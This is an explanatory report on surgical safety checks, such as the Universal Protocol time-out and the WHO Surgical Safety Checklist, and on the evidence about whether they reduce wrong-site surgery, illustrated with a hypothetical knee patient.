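The time-out can catch a swap between patients whose paperwork and marks are all in order. Suppose the next woman on the list needs a ligament rebuilt, also in her left knee. Staff verified her documents on the ward and the surgeon marked the correct knee, but a late change brings her into theatre in Pardoe's slot. The surgeon is still expecting Pardoe, so is about to trim cartilage. The knee and the mark won't reveal the mistake, but reading the wristband aloud should. Verification could also catch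 the swap if staff repeated it at the theatre door, but the hospital may have chosen to verify only on the ward.

In 2003 the team also had to confirm, at minimum, that the patient was in the correct position and that the correct implants and any special equipment were available. The 2025 edition no longer lists either item for the time-out. A shorter list is easier to complete with full attention, but the earlier verification is now the only required check on implants. Hospitals can still add such items. William Beaumont Hospital in Michigan turned its time-out into a longer briefing that covered antibiotics, blood and special instruments, according to Relias Media.

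The hospital also decides who starts the time-out and in what order people speak. Medical Arts Surgery Centers in Miami had nurses start it and had someone monitor one case a day for compliance. Mayo recommended that the nurse and the anaesthetist verify the details before the surgeon does, because people tend to say "Yes, doctor" once the surgeon has said everything is fine. The Joint Commission's minimum doesn't specify the order, so a hospital where the surgeon starts and dominates the time-out can still comply.

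The protocol requires another time-out when a patient has more than one procedure and the person performing them changes. If one surgeon operates on a patient's knee and a hand surgeon then operates on her wrist, the team must stop again before the wrist procedure. If the same surgeon does both, one time-out is enough, even though the surgeon could still choose the wrong wrist.

The rule seems to cover nerve blocks too. A block is an invasive procedure, and if the anaesthetist gives it and the surgeon then operates, the person performing has changed, so the block and the operation should each have a separate time-out. Many reported wrong-side errors are blocks and pain injections, and a time-out held only before the surgeon's incision is too late to prevent a wrong-side block.

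The timing is also a compromise. A time-out just before the incision lets the team see which leg the assistant prepared, but by then Pardoe cannot take part. She could answer for herself before anaesthesia, when nobody has prepared the leg yet. The Joint Commission's guidance lets hospitals either hold the time-out before anaesthesia or add another one then. Adding one is safer, since the numbered requirement still puts the time-out immediately before the procedure. The WHO checklist has a separate pause before anaesthesia for this purpose.

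### Does the operation still have to wait?

The 2003 protocol required teams to conduct the time-out in a "fail-safe" mode, meaning that "the procedure is not started until any questions or concerns are resolved." Without this rule, a team could record a completed time-out even if a nurse had voiced a doubt and the surgeon had only replied that everything was fine.

None of the three hospital requirements for 2026 contains the sentence. It still appears, almost unchanged, in the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*, which sets out what the commission's inspectors, called surveyors, look for. Other explanatory rules from earlier editions were treated differently, and the table shows where each one appears.

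| Rule | 2003 | Hospitals, 2025 | Hospitals, 2026 | Outpatient centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure waits until questions are resolved | Protocol | Rationale | Surveyors' guide | Rationale |
| Staff deal with missing information and discrepancies before starting | Protocol | Rationale | Not in the requirement or the guide's entry on verification | Rationale |
| No mark is needed if the practitioner stays with the patient from decision to procedure | Guidance | Introduction | Not in the requirement or the guide's entry on marking | Introduction |

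The move probably changes little in practice. The sentence about waiting was already outside the numbered elements in 2025, and the team must still "agree" on patient, site and procedure. If the technician insists that the plan was for Pardoe's right knee, the team has not agreed. But the old rule was broader than the numbered elements because it covered any concern. The team might agree on all three points even if the technician worries that the scan on the screen belongs to someone else. A hospital that writes its policy from the 2026 requirements alone could leave out the old rule without noticing, so it should include the rule explicitly.

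It is less clear whether practitioners who stay with the patient are still exempt from marking the site. Under the 2025 edition, a doctor who examined an infected finger, obtained consent and drained it without leaving the room did not need to mark it, but still needed a time-out. The 2026 hospital requirement does not mention this exemption. The Joint Commission says nothing has changed, so surveyors may well continue to accept it, but a cautious hospital would check with the Commission.

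Even with the old sentence in place, "fail-safe" was too strong a term. In engineering, a fail-safe device goes to a safe state when something breaks, as a train's air brakes come on when they lose pressure. A time-out has no such default, so if nobody notices the wrong knee, or someone notices but keeps quiet, the operation goes ahead.

The protocol is also vague about how to settle a disagreement. The 2003 guidance called for hospitals to have a process for reconciling different answers, but the current minimum requirements do not include this. A sensible policy would have the team recheck the consent form, the scan and the notes instead of letting the most senior person decide. AHRQ cites research in which rechecking the patient's information could resolve such discrepancies.

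Surveyors make unannounced visits to check whether a hospital follows these steps. They watch procedures, read policies and records, and ask staff who leads the time-out and what happens when someone does not follow the process. For the verification step, they also ask whether staff feel safe to speak up and, if possible, interview a patient. Hospitals also have a financial reason to prevent these errors, because Medicare has not paid for them since 2009, according to the Joint Commission's *Right Patient, Right Care* (2025).

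Paper records are weaker evidence than observation. Staff do not have to document that they used the verification list for each patient, so Pardoe's notes might not show whether anyone did. They do have to document the time-out, but the hospital chooses how. Siddiqui describes one method for pathologists who take fine-needle samples. Their report includes a standard passage stating that the doctor identified the patient with two identifiers, verified the site with the patient and marked the lesion. The passage does not show how carefully the doctor checked.

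## What does the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist add?

The Universal Protocol addresses one danger, an operation that differs from the plan. The WHO checklist also covers several more common ones, such as infection, heavy bleeding and a blocked airway. It also sets a fixed time, just before anaesthesia, for staff to ask the patient what is about to happen.

### From ten objectives to one page

In 2007 WHO began a two-year campaign on surgical safety. Nearly 100 experts contributed to its *Guidelines for Safe Surgery* (2009), which has ten objectives. The first is "The team will operate on the correct patient at the correct site". Topics covered by the others include anaesthetics, blood loss, infection, instruments left inside patients and communication within the team.

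WHO condensed the objectives into a one-page checklist and launched it in June 2008. The version hospitals piloted had 19 items, but the number varies with the edition and the method of counting. In *Surgical checklists*, a review of 33 studies, Treadwell, Lucas and Tsou (2014) count 22 items on the revised 2009 form.

In its implementation manual, WHO (2009) recommends that each part of the list have five to nine items and take no more than a minute. Hospitals may add items or adapt the wording, but WHO strongly discourages them from dropping a step just because it is difficult. *Checking In On The Checklist*, a review by the surgical safety charity Lifebox, found that a decade after the launch, facilities in 70% of the world's countries reported using the list. One hospital is enough for a country to count, so the figure is not the share of hospitals that use it.

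### Who answers what

One coordinator, often the circulating nurse, leads the team through three pauses and asks for each answer aloud.

| Pause | Patient, site, procedure and consent | Other hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, before anaesthesia | The patient confirms identity, site, procedure and consent. The coordinator looks for the site mark. | The anaesthetist answers questions about equipment and drugs, allergies, the airway and the risk of losing more than half a litre of blood. The coordinator checks that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. |
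| Time-out, before the incision | The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each confirm the patient's name, the procedure and the site. The coordinator checks that any essential scans are on display. | Team members give their names and roles. They confirm that the patient has had any antibiotics within the past hour, and discuss critical steps, expected blood loss, sterility and equipment. |
| Sign-out, before the patient leaves theatre | The nurse confirms which procedure the surgeon performed and reads out the specimen labels, including the patient's name. | The nurse confirms the counts of instruments, sponges and needles and reports faulty equipment. The team discusses the patient's recovery. |

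At sign-in, Joan Pardoe confirms all four points and the coordinator finds the surgeon's initials on her left knee. If Pardoe were a child or too confused to answer, a guardian or relative could confirm them for her. If nobody could, as in an emergency, WHO wants the team to understand why and agree before going ahead.

WHO prefers, but does not require, the surgeon to attend the sign-in. Pardoe could say "left" to a nurse and an anaesthetist while the surgeon, still in another theatre, expects to operate on a right knee. The team would then have to reconcile the two accounts at the time-out, when Pardoe will probably be asleep. A nurse who heard her answer at the sign-in can still repeat it, which is a good reason to have the same nurse at both pauses.

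Introductions at the time-out may improve patient safety, even in a team that works together every day. WHO's question-and-answer page *Patient safety* (2014) cites evidence that people who have spoken aloud once are more likely to raise a concern later. A technician who has already given a name and role may find it easier to say that the wrong leg is in the holder.

The sign-out comes too late to prevent a wrong procedure. WHO included the question about the procedure because surgeons sometimes change or extend an operation partway through. The question could also reveal a mistake before the patient leaves theatre, when the surgeon may still be able to do the intended operation. Reading out the specimen labels helps prevent errors in later treatment. If a laboratory receives one woman's tissue under another woman's name, the second woman may later consent to an operation that all her paperwork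 supports but she does not need.

### How it compares with the Universal Protocol

The Joint Commission lets hospitals choose when to verify the details with the patient, and a hospital may do so only on admission. WHO's sign-in takes place immediately before anaesthesia, so Pardoe's answer can expose errors that arose on the ward or during a late change to the theatre list. The sign-in can also prevent a wrong-side nerve block if the anaesthetist waits for it before giving the block.

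WHO is also stricter about who marks the site. Its coordinator should confirm that the surgeon performing the operation made the mark, whereas the Joint Commission allows some delegation. WHO also gives the coordinator explicit authority to stop the team from moving to the next phase until it has dealt with every step. This authority depends on the coordinator's willingness to use it. WHO acknowledges in its manual that doing so may "alienate or irritate" colleagues and tells hospitals to choose the coordinator carefully.

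In other respects the checklist covers less than the Universal Protocol. It has no separate stage for gathering the consent form, history and test results before the patient arrives in theatre. The manual tells the team to confirm the patient, procedure and site aloud, but it doesn't tell them to read these from the consent form, so they could instead confirm what is on the theatre list. Implants are not a standard item, though WHO suggests adding them and the surgeon can mention them when describing the critical steps.

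A small change in wording may also have weakened the check on scans. In the pilot hospitals' version, the team confirmed that all essential imaging "for the correct patient" was on display. The 2009 form has only "Is essential imaging displayed?", so a coordinator could truthfully answer yes while another patient's scan is on the screen.

A hospital can use the two schemes together. Treadwell and colleagues point out that a hospital can carry out the Universal Protocol with a checklist, though the protocol is not itself one. A US hospital that adopted only the WHO form would still need its own process for verifying documents beforehand.

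### Deaths and complications

Four large studies measured patient outcomes when hospitals introduced surgical checklists. Three covered the WHO list or similar short lists, and the fourth covered SURPASS, a much longer Dutch list. The studies counted different complications in different kinds of patient, so rates cannot be compared between rows of the table.

| Hospitals | Design | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
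|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals in eight countries | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Six Dutch hospitals using SURPASS | Before and after, with five comparison hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients |
| Two Norwegian hospitals | Five specialties started in random order | 1.6% to 1.0%, consistent with no change | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, consistent with no change | 3.86% to 3.82%, consistent with no change |

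In the pilot study that made the checklist famous, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The eight hospitals ranged from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. Complication rates fell at all eight, but the fall was statistically significant at only three.

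More than a third of the overall fall in complications came from one hospital with 9% of the patients. Surgical wound infections there fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, while the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%. A checklist could plausibly help in this way, because antibiotics given at the correct time are known to prevent infection. The overall result remained significant when the researchers left out any single hospital.

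The results at another hospital are harder to explain. Its staff already carried out all six tracked safety measures in 94% of operations, and this figure did not change. Yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new briefings may have improved teamwork, which the researchers did not measure, or the cause may have been unrelated to the checklist.

A before-and-after study cannot establish that the checklist caused the improvement, because anything else that changed at the same time could have produced it. The pilot hospitals also received feedback on their weak points before they introduced the checklist, along with training and a visit from the lead researchers. Staff may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found similar improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, and kept the study under a year to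 limit the influence of longer trends. These precautions are reasonable but don't replace a comparison group.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) came closer to a fair test in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They used a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually receives the treatment, in random order. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist three to four weeks apart, so some were using it while others still worked as before. This helps to separate the effect of the checklist from changes that affected everyone.

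The complication rate was 19.9% in the 2,212 operations before the checklist was introduced and 12.4% in the 3,083 after. The more often quoted figure of 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts. The 12.4% figure is fairer because teams may skip the checklist when an operation is urgent or going badly. Patients also went home 0.8 days earlier on average. Deaths fell sharply at the smaller hospital but hardly changed at the larger one.

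In the other 820 operations, where the team skipped some or all of the list, the complication rate works out at about 15%, still well below 19.9%, so completing the list cannot account for the whole improvement. This may be partly because orthopaedic operations, which had relatively few complications, rose from 33% to 55% of the total. The effect persisted after statistical adjustment for specialty, urgency, age and other illnesses, but with only five groups to put in random order, some imbalance could remain.

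de Vries, Hollmann and Smorenburg (2009), in *Development and validation of the SURgical PAtient Safety System (SURPASS) checklist*, describe a list that extends checks beyond the operating theatre to the patient's whole stay, from admission to discharge. It has about 90 items, including medication, marking the side of the operation and instructions for care afterwards. The case for such a long list is that 53% to 70% of surgical errors occur outside the operating theatre, according to estimates that Treadwell and colleagues cite.

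Complications and deaths fell in the six hospitals that introduced SURPASS but not in the five comparison hospitals, so a general trend in Dutch surgery is unlikely to explain the improvement. The improvement was also larger where staff completed more of the checklist. However, the researchers did not assign hospitals at random. Even SURPASS begins at admission, which is too late to prevent a mistake in the clinic letter.

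### The dispute over Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Researchers treated this as a natural experiment and compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. Across more than 200,000 operations, far more than in the pilot, they found no significant change in deaths or complications.

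Allowing for chance, the result is compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death and up to a tenth in the odds of a complication, but not with benefits as large as those in the pilot, where deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third.

WHO replied that the researchers did not know how often teams had really used the list, and that three months was too short to expect a benefit. The objection about time is weak. In the pilot, data collection resumed during the first week of checklist use, and most hospitals finished that phase within three months. The Dutch study also covered three months before and three months after its checklist was introduced. If three months is too short to find a benefit in Ontario, the positive results in these two studies need another explanation.

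The complaint about how the checklist is used is much stronger. A ministry that counts completed checklists may get a very different number from the number of conversations that took place. If a nurse ticked every box after the operation, the hospital could still report full compliance. The pilot hospitals, by contrast, had a local project leader, management support and staff training, and started in no more than four operating rooms each.

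The two sides are partly answering different questions. The pilot and the Norwegian trial suggest that a checklist can help when a hospital works to introduce it. Ontario's results show that requiring one across a province does not reliably produce the same benefit. WHO accepted much of this when it wrote that "simply telling people to use the Checklist won't work". Ontario's experience is probably the better guide for a health minister deciding whether to make the checklist compulsory.

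WHO's defence also makes the checklist harder to test. If poor use can explain away any disappointing result, a study can count against the list only if the researchers record how teams use it. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a review of 300 studies, found that only 38% described how teams completed the list. It also found clearer effects on the teams than on their patients.

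Meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have not resolved the dispute. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three of them. All three linked the WHO list to fewer deaths and complications, but confidence in their results was "critically low", the bottom grade on the scale, and most of the underlying studies were observational. Pooling only randomised trials doesn't help much either, because there are few of them. In one such analysis, 5,295 of the 6,060 cases came from the Norwegian trial.

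The benefit may also depend on how safe a hospital already was. A review of 25 studies found fewer complications in poorer settings but no apparent effect in developed countries, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US healthcare research agency's patient safety website. The Norwegian and Dutch results are evidence against such a sharp division. Still, a hospital that already gives antibiotics on time and monitors every patient's oxygen has less to gain from a reminder to do so.

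### Why these totals say little about wrong-site surgery

The checklist could halve deaths without preventing any wrong-site surgery, because such errors are too rare to affect the totals. At the highest published estimate, 4.5 per 10,000 procedures, about two of the 3,955 patients treated after the pilot introduced the checklist would have had wrong-site surgery if it gave no protection. The fall in complications meant that roughly 160 fewer patients in a group of that size had them. Preventing every wrong-site operation would therefore explain about 1% of the improvement, and at the lowest estimate there would probably have been no cases to prevent.

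Many of these errors would not appear in the complication totals. The pilot and the Norwegian trial counted problems such as infections, bleeding, pneumonia and unplanned returns to theatre, but neither listed wrong-site surgery as a complication. If Pardoe's surgeon opened her healthy knee, noticed the mistake and then operated on the correct one, Pardoe might go home that evening with no infection and no need to return to theatre. The researchers could well have recorded her operation as free of complications.

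For the same reason, Ontario's result does not show that the checklist fails to prevent wrong-site surgery. In each three-month period, Ontario had about 4,000 patients with complications and, at the highest estimate, fewer than 50 wrong-site operations. The checklist could have prevented half of those operations without visibly changing the overall complication rate.

The pilot's most relevant finding is that teams confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud in 54.4% of operations before they adopted the checklist and in 92.3% afterwards. At one hospital, the rate rose from zero to 86%. Far more patients therefore had a check that could have caught a wrong-site error, but the researchers did not report how many errors it caught.

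Treadwell and colleagues consider it unfeasible to run a trial large enough to measure the effect on wrong-site surgery directly. If wrong-site surgery occurred in one operation in 10,000 and a checklist halved that rate, researchers would need about 470,000 operations with the checklist and another 470,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be almost 120 times as large as the pilot's.

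## Do these checks prevent wrong-site and wrong-procedure operations?

These checks prevent some wrong-site and wrong-procedure operations. Hospitals have described cases in which a team found the error during the check and stopped, but nobody has measured what share of these operations the checks prevent. No randomised trial has tested whether they reduce wrong-site surgery, and the existing studies are small, lack a comparison group or rely on reviewers' opinions about past cases.

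### How large a trial would have to be

The estimate of 470,000 operations in each group was based on an assumed rate of one wrong-site surgery per 10,000 operations. But published rates differ fiftyfold, and the size of the trial depends heavily on which rate is correct.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of operations, *n*, in each group:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

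Here *p*₁ is the error rate without the checks and *p*₂ the rate with them. Setting the two *z* values at 1.96 and 0.84 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% and gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the checks halve the error rate, the formula simplifies to about 47 divided by *p*₁, because both rates are very small.

| Error rate without the checks | Operations needed in each group |
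|---|---|
| 0.09 per 10,000 | 5.2 million |
| 1 per 10,000 | 470,000 |
| 4.5 per 10,000 | 105,000 |

At the lowest rate, the trial would need about 10.5 million operations across both groups. That equals all surgery in England for two and a half years, based on the 4.2 million operations a year that Panesar, Noble and colleagues (2011) report in *Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery*. Whatever the rate, the trial would have to run until about 47 patients in one group and 24 in the other had undergone the wrong operation.

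A real trial would have to be even larger. The formula is valid only if researchers assign each operation at random, but a team that has learned to hold a time-out can't easily unlearn it for the next patient. Researchers would have to assign whole hospitals instead, which takes more patients because results within one hospital tend to be similar. If the checks cut errors by a quarter instead of a half, each group would need to be nearly five times as large. Researchers would also have trouble finding US hospitals for the unchecked group, because accredited ones have had to follow the Universal Protocol since 2004.

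A case-control study would be more practical. Researchers would start with known wrong-site operations, match each one with similar operations that went correctly, and compare how well the teams did the checks. This might take hundreds of operations instead of millions. However, staff would know how each operation ended, and people tend to remember lapses when describing an operation that went wrong.

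### The Cochrane review

*Interventions for reducing wrong-site surgery and invasive clinical procedures* (Algie, Mahar and colleagues, 2015) is a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence under strict rules. It covers dentistry and nerve blocks as well as surgery. The reviewers searched for all randomised trials of ways to reduce wrong-site surgery and procedures, and for before-and-after studies with either comparison sites or at least three measurements before the change and three after it.

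The reviewers searched in 2012 and 2014 and found more than 6,500 references. Two studies qualified, neither of them randomised. The large WHO checklist pilot did not qualify because its researchers hadn't counted wrong-site operations.

One of the two, from a university hospital in Taiwan, was about wrong tooth extractions. Staff interviewed the people involved in each error within 72 hours, and a committee of dentists used the findings to write guidelines. From 1999 the hospital trained its junior dentists with real cases, the guidelines and feedback. In the three years before the training, the yearly error rate was between 0.025% and 0.046%, or about eight wrong extractions in total among 24,406. In the next three years there were none among 28,084.

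Algie and colleagues fitted trend lines to the yearly figures and estimated an immediate drop of 4.5 errors a year. That is more than the hospital's earlier average of roughly three a year, because the method assumes that an upward trend based on only three yearly figures would have continued. Errors probably did fall, but the study tested a training course for junior dentists, so it is poor evidence about time-outs.

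The other study did test the Universal Protocol, in about 22,700 brain and spinal operations at a university hospital in Peoria, Illinois. The original researchers found significantly fewer wrong-site operations in 2005–2011 than in 1999–2004. Algie and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the rate had already been falling steeply and was close to zero when the hospital introduced the protocol. They estimated a drop of about 8 per 10,000 at that point, with a margin of error from a fall of 18 to a rise of 2.

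Almost all of the decline at Peoria was in operations at the wrong level of the spine, and greater use of imaging during operations could explain it. The hospital recorded only one wrong-side operation and no wrong-patient operations, so its results provide little evidence about whether the protocol would prevent surgery on Joan Pardoe's healthy knee.

Algie and colleagues also describe a study they excluded. Its researchers replaced the ink mark with a signed diagram of the body and recorded one wrong-site operation in more than 112,500 procedures. That equals the lowest published estimate of the usual rate, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the diagram helped.

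### Asking which errors the checks could have stopped

Some researchers have read reports of past errors and judged which ones the checks would have prevented, which avoids the need for a huge trial. Kwaan and colleagues did this in 2006 with the records of a US malpractice insurer. Excluding wrong-level spinal surgery, they found 25 wrong-site cases in 2,826,367 operations between 1985 and 2004, or one in 112,994. Stahel, Mehler and colleagues (2009) note in *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* that critics considered this rate far too low because many of these errors never lead to a claim.

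Medical records were available for 13 of the 25 cases. Kwaan's team judged that the Universal Protocol might have prevented eight of those 13 (62%), according to AHRQ PSNet's *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery* (2008). With so few cases, chance alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 86%.

Panesar and colleagues applied the same approach to the WHO checklist. They searched England's national incident database for orthopaedic errors from 2008 that staff had labelled as wrong site surgery. Of the 316 reports, 183 were about something else. Two reviewers, one of them a clinician, then rated how likely the checklist would have been to prevent each of the remaining 133 incidents.

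| Error | Incidents | Judged preventable by the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong side on the theatre list | 51 | 0 |
| Wrong side on the consent form | 52 | 4 |
| Wrong side marked on the patient | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong patient | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong-side nerve block | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong-side implant | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong-side surgery | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **133** | **28** |

The overall result, 21%, is low because 121 of the incidents were near misses, mostly mistakes in paperwork. A checklist that the team reads in theatre cannot stop a clerk from typing the wrong side on the theatre list two days earlier, although it may well stop the surgeon from acting on the mistake. Among the 12 incidents that harmed a patient, the reviewers thought the checklist would have prevented ten. The other two involved a consent form that named the wrong side.

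Clarke (2011), in *Quarterly Update*, reports a more optimistic review from Pennsylvania. Analysts at the state's Patient Safety Authority compared 431 wrong-site reports with 21 recommended practices. For all but five reports, they found at least one practice that might have helped. In 72% of the reports, the surgeon or anaesthetist might have avoided the error by checking the details with the patient beforehand. In 49 cases, the only practice that might have helped was taking an image during the operation, mainly to find the correct level of the spine.

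Kwaan's team put the preventable share at 62%, Panesar's at 21% and the Pennsylvania analysts at 99%. Much of the difference arises because they asked different questions. Kwaan's team considered one protocol, Panesar's often had to ask whether the checklist could stop a clerical mistake from arising, and the Pennsylvania analysts asked whether any of 21 practices could possibly have helped. None of these figures estimates how many errors the checks prevent in practice.

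Hindsight affects all of them. A reviewer who reads that Pardoe's surgeon opened her right knee although the consent form named the left can easily see that reading the form aloud would have exposed the mistake. The team in theatre had no such warning. They may have completed hundreds of time-outs without finding an error, and a team member could read "left knee" aloud while everyone looked at a right knee under the drapes. The reviewer is therefore judging what a check could catch if everyone did it perfectly.

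Having two reviewers doesn't solve this, because two people who know the outcome can share the same optimism about what was preventable. Panesar's two reviewers agreed almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) and rated all 20 wrong-side blocks, implants and operations as preventable. Yet reports from hospitals include wrong-side operations that went ahead after a completed time-out.

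### Twenty years of reports from Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania is one of the few places that require hospitals to report near misses as well as completed errors. Clarke, Johnston and Finley (2007) analysed the first 30 months of reports, from June 2004 to December 2006, in *Getting surgery right*. Of the 427 reports, 253 (59%) were near misses. In the other 174, someone started the wrong procedure, and in 83 of those they completed it.

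In 31 cases a formal time-out failed to prevent the error. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Doing the "Right" Things to Correct Wrong-Site Surgery* (2007) describes a patient who was due for keyhole surgery on the right knee. The team held the time-out before anyone had put a leg in the holder. The surgeon then put the left leg in it and inserted a needle into the left knee before noticing the mistake.

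The 31 cases show that a time-out can fail, but not how often. Calculating the failure rate would require knowing how many errors were still present when a time-out began, including those it caught. The rate would be 50% if time-outs caught 31 other errors, but about 1% if they caught 3,100. In a further group of reports, the time-out came too late to prevent the error because the anaesthetist had already treated the wrong side.

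Pennsylvania's reports cannot show whether the Universal Protocol worked, because the state's reporting system started within weeks of it and there are no earlier figures for comparison. The reports did not become less frequent after the protocol took effect, but staff who are learning to use a new system may report more each year, which could hide a real improvement.

A clearer improvement seemed to follow a prevention programme that the state began in December 2007. Reports fell from an average of 19 a quarter to 12, and the rate per procedure fell by 40%, according to Becker's ASC's *Wrong Site Surgery Decrease Significantly During Two Year Program*. By 2011, however, the state's analysts had noticed that reports rose and fell in a "puzzling multiyear cycle" (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, *Time-Out! Wrong-Site Surgery Update*, 2011). If reports peaked just before the programme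 and dipped two years later as part of that cycle, some of the fall would have occurred without the programme.

Later analyses extend the counts. Arnold (2018) continued the original series to 2017 in *Update on Wrong-Site Surgery*. Yonash and Taylor (2020) made a separate count in *Wrong-Site Surgery in Pennsylvania During 2015–2019*, and Taylor, Quesenberry and Yonash (2026) covered the years to 2024 in *Wrong-Site Surgery*. The periods in the table overlap, and the counts exclude near misses.

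| Period | Wrong-site events | Average per year | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 to December 2006 | 174 | 70 | Clarke, Johnston and Finley |
| June 2004 to June 2011 | 444 | 63 | Clarke |
| July 2004 to September 2017 | 779 | 59 | Arnold |
| 2015 to 2019 | 368 | 74 | Yonash and Taylor |
| 2015 to 2024 | 664 | 66 | Taylor and colleagues |

The original series declined slowly. The newer one starts higher, perhaps because the researchers counted more kinds of procedure. If both newer analyses used the same definitions, the annual average fell from 74 in 2015–2019 to 59 in 2020–2024. Chance would rarely produce such a drop, but hospitals cancelled many operations during the pandemic.

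Pennsylvania still has more than one of these errors a week after two decades of required checks, so the checks have not come close to eliminating wrong-site surgery. They may have moderately reduced it, but nobody knows how many errors there would have been without them.

### The Veterans hospitals

The Pennsylvania table gives only yearly counts, but researchers at the Veterans Health Administration calculated its error rate per operation. Neily, Soncrant and colleagues (2018) report in *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* that the rate of the most serious errors in its operating theatres fell by 73% between 2000 and 2017, from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000 procedures. That is a drop from six or seven cases a year to about two.

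The rate of errors of all severities combined rose from 0.4 per 10,000 procedures in 2006–2009 to 0.53 in 2010–2017, probably because of wider reporting. A system introduced in 2010 made clear that staff had to report cases such as the implantation of an expired lens, and they reported 52 of these. If all 52 happened in operating theatres, excluding them would lower the later rate to 0.37, which would mean that the overall rate hardly changed between the two periods.

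Neily and colleagues argue that serious errors really fell, rather than going unreported, because staff kept reporting near misses. The figures support this only weakly, since near-miss reports also fell, from an average of 39 a year in 2006–2009 to 26 a year in 2010–2017. Staff at each hospital also grade the severity of their own cases, so the rate of serious errors would fall if they became more reluctant to use the top grade. Still, the decline was large and was measured across 6.6 million procedures.

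The checks may account for only part of the improvement. The Veterans hospitals also trained surgical teams to brief one another and speak up, and shared lessons from errors every quarter. In 2013 they tightened the rules for confirming the level of the spine with an X-ray. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the checks from that of the training. The most common root cause of the 2010–2017 errors was a time-out done incorrectly or incompletely, which made up 28% of the causes investigators listed.

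*Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes a neurosurgery department in Newcastle that also combined a check with team training. Over the next 82 months, the department had no wrong-side operations in roughly 21,000 where that error was possible. With a true error rate of 1.4 per 10,000, it would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of this record. That rate is well within the published range, so the record alone cannot show that the department had become unusually safe.

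### Five wrong teeth in Manchester

Bailey, Tickle and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic review of patient safety interventions in dentistry*, describe a checklist for tooth extractions at Central Manchester University Hospitals. Dentists there removed five wrong teeth between 2009 and 2012, and none in the 24 months after the hospital introduced a revised checklist in 2012.

If Manchester's old error rate had continued, the probability of seeing no errors in 24 months by chance would be between 4% and 8%. The earlier period lasted between three and four years, depending on when in 2012 it ended, so at the old rate Manchester would expect 2.5 to 3.3 errors in 24 months. If errors happen independently at a steady average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is *e*^(−λ), where λ is the number expected.

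That calculation treats the old rate as known exactly, although it comes from only five errors. A fairer measure is the probability that all five would fall in the earlier period if the rate had never changed. This is (36/60)⁵, or 8%, if that period lasted three years, and (48/72)⁵, or 13%, if it lasted four. The result is encouraging, but most researchers would not rule out chance. By the same method, the probability for the Taiwanese hospital is only about 0.2%, because it had more errors before the change and a longer period without any afterwards.

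Manchester had also been using a checklist since January 2009, so all five errors happened while one was officially in use. Audits showed that staff often didn't follow it. Before introducing the new version, the hospital involved clinical staff in writing it and trained everyone. A later audit found 100% compliance. Compliance therefore changed along with the checklist itself, and if the improvement was real, the training may have mattered as much as the wording.

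A hospital is also most likely to revise its checklist after an unlucky run of errors, and it would usually have fewer errors in the next two years even if the new version did nothing. Departments that then have no errors are the most likely to publish an article about it, which adds to the bias. If 100 dental departments each averaged one wrong extraction a year and all adopted a useless checklist, about 14 of them would have no errors in the next two years by chance. Bailey and colleagues describe another clinic that went from five wrong extractions in two years to none in one year, again without a comparison group.

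### Are the near misses proof enough?

Some people would argue that a trial is unnecessary because each near miss is a wrong operation that the checks prevented. Clarke describes a case in which staff had cleaned and draped a patient's wrong leg, and nobody had checked for a mark before the patient entered theatre. The team noticed the error during the time-out, took the drapes down and started again with the correct leg. The time-out probably helped to prevent an operation on the wrong leg.

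Cases like this show that the checks sometimes work, but not how often, or what would have happened without them. The surgeon might have noticed the unmarked skin a moment later. Many near misses were also caught by something other than the time-out. The sources of rescue that Clarke, Johnston and Finley list include patients (57), checks of the consent form (43) and circulating nurses (30). A patient usually has to be awake to object, so these figures support the earlier checks more than the final pause.

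A high number of near misses is not a reliable sign of safety. If two hospitals do the same amount of surgery, and one makes 100 errors and catches 90 while the other makes 20 and catches 19, the first has far more near misses. But ten of its patients have the wrong operation, compared with one at the second.

Pennsylvania's 59% also doesn't measure the share of errors that hospitals caught, because staff report only a fraction of near misses. *A survey of surgical team members' perceptions of near misses* cites an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as actual events. At that ratio, Pennsylvania would have had about 52,000 near misses alongside its 174 wrong procedures, but hospitals reported 253.

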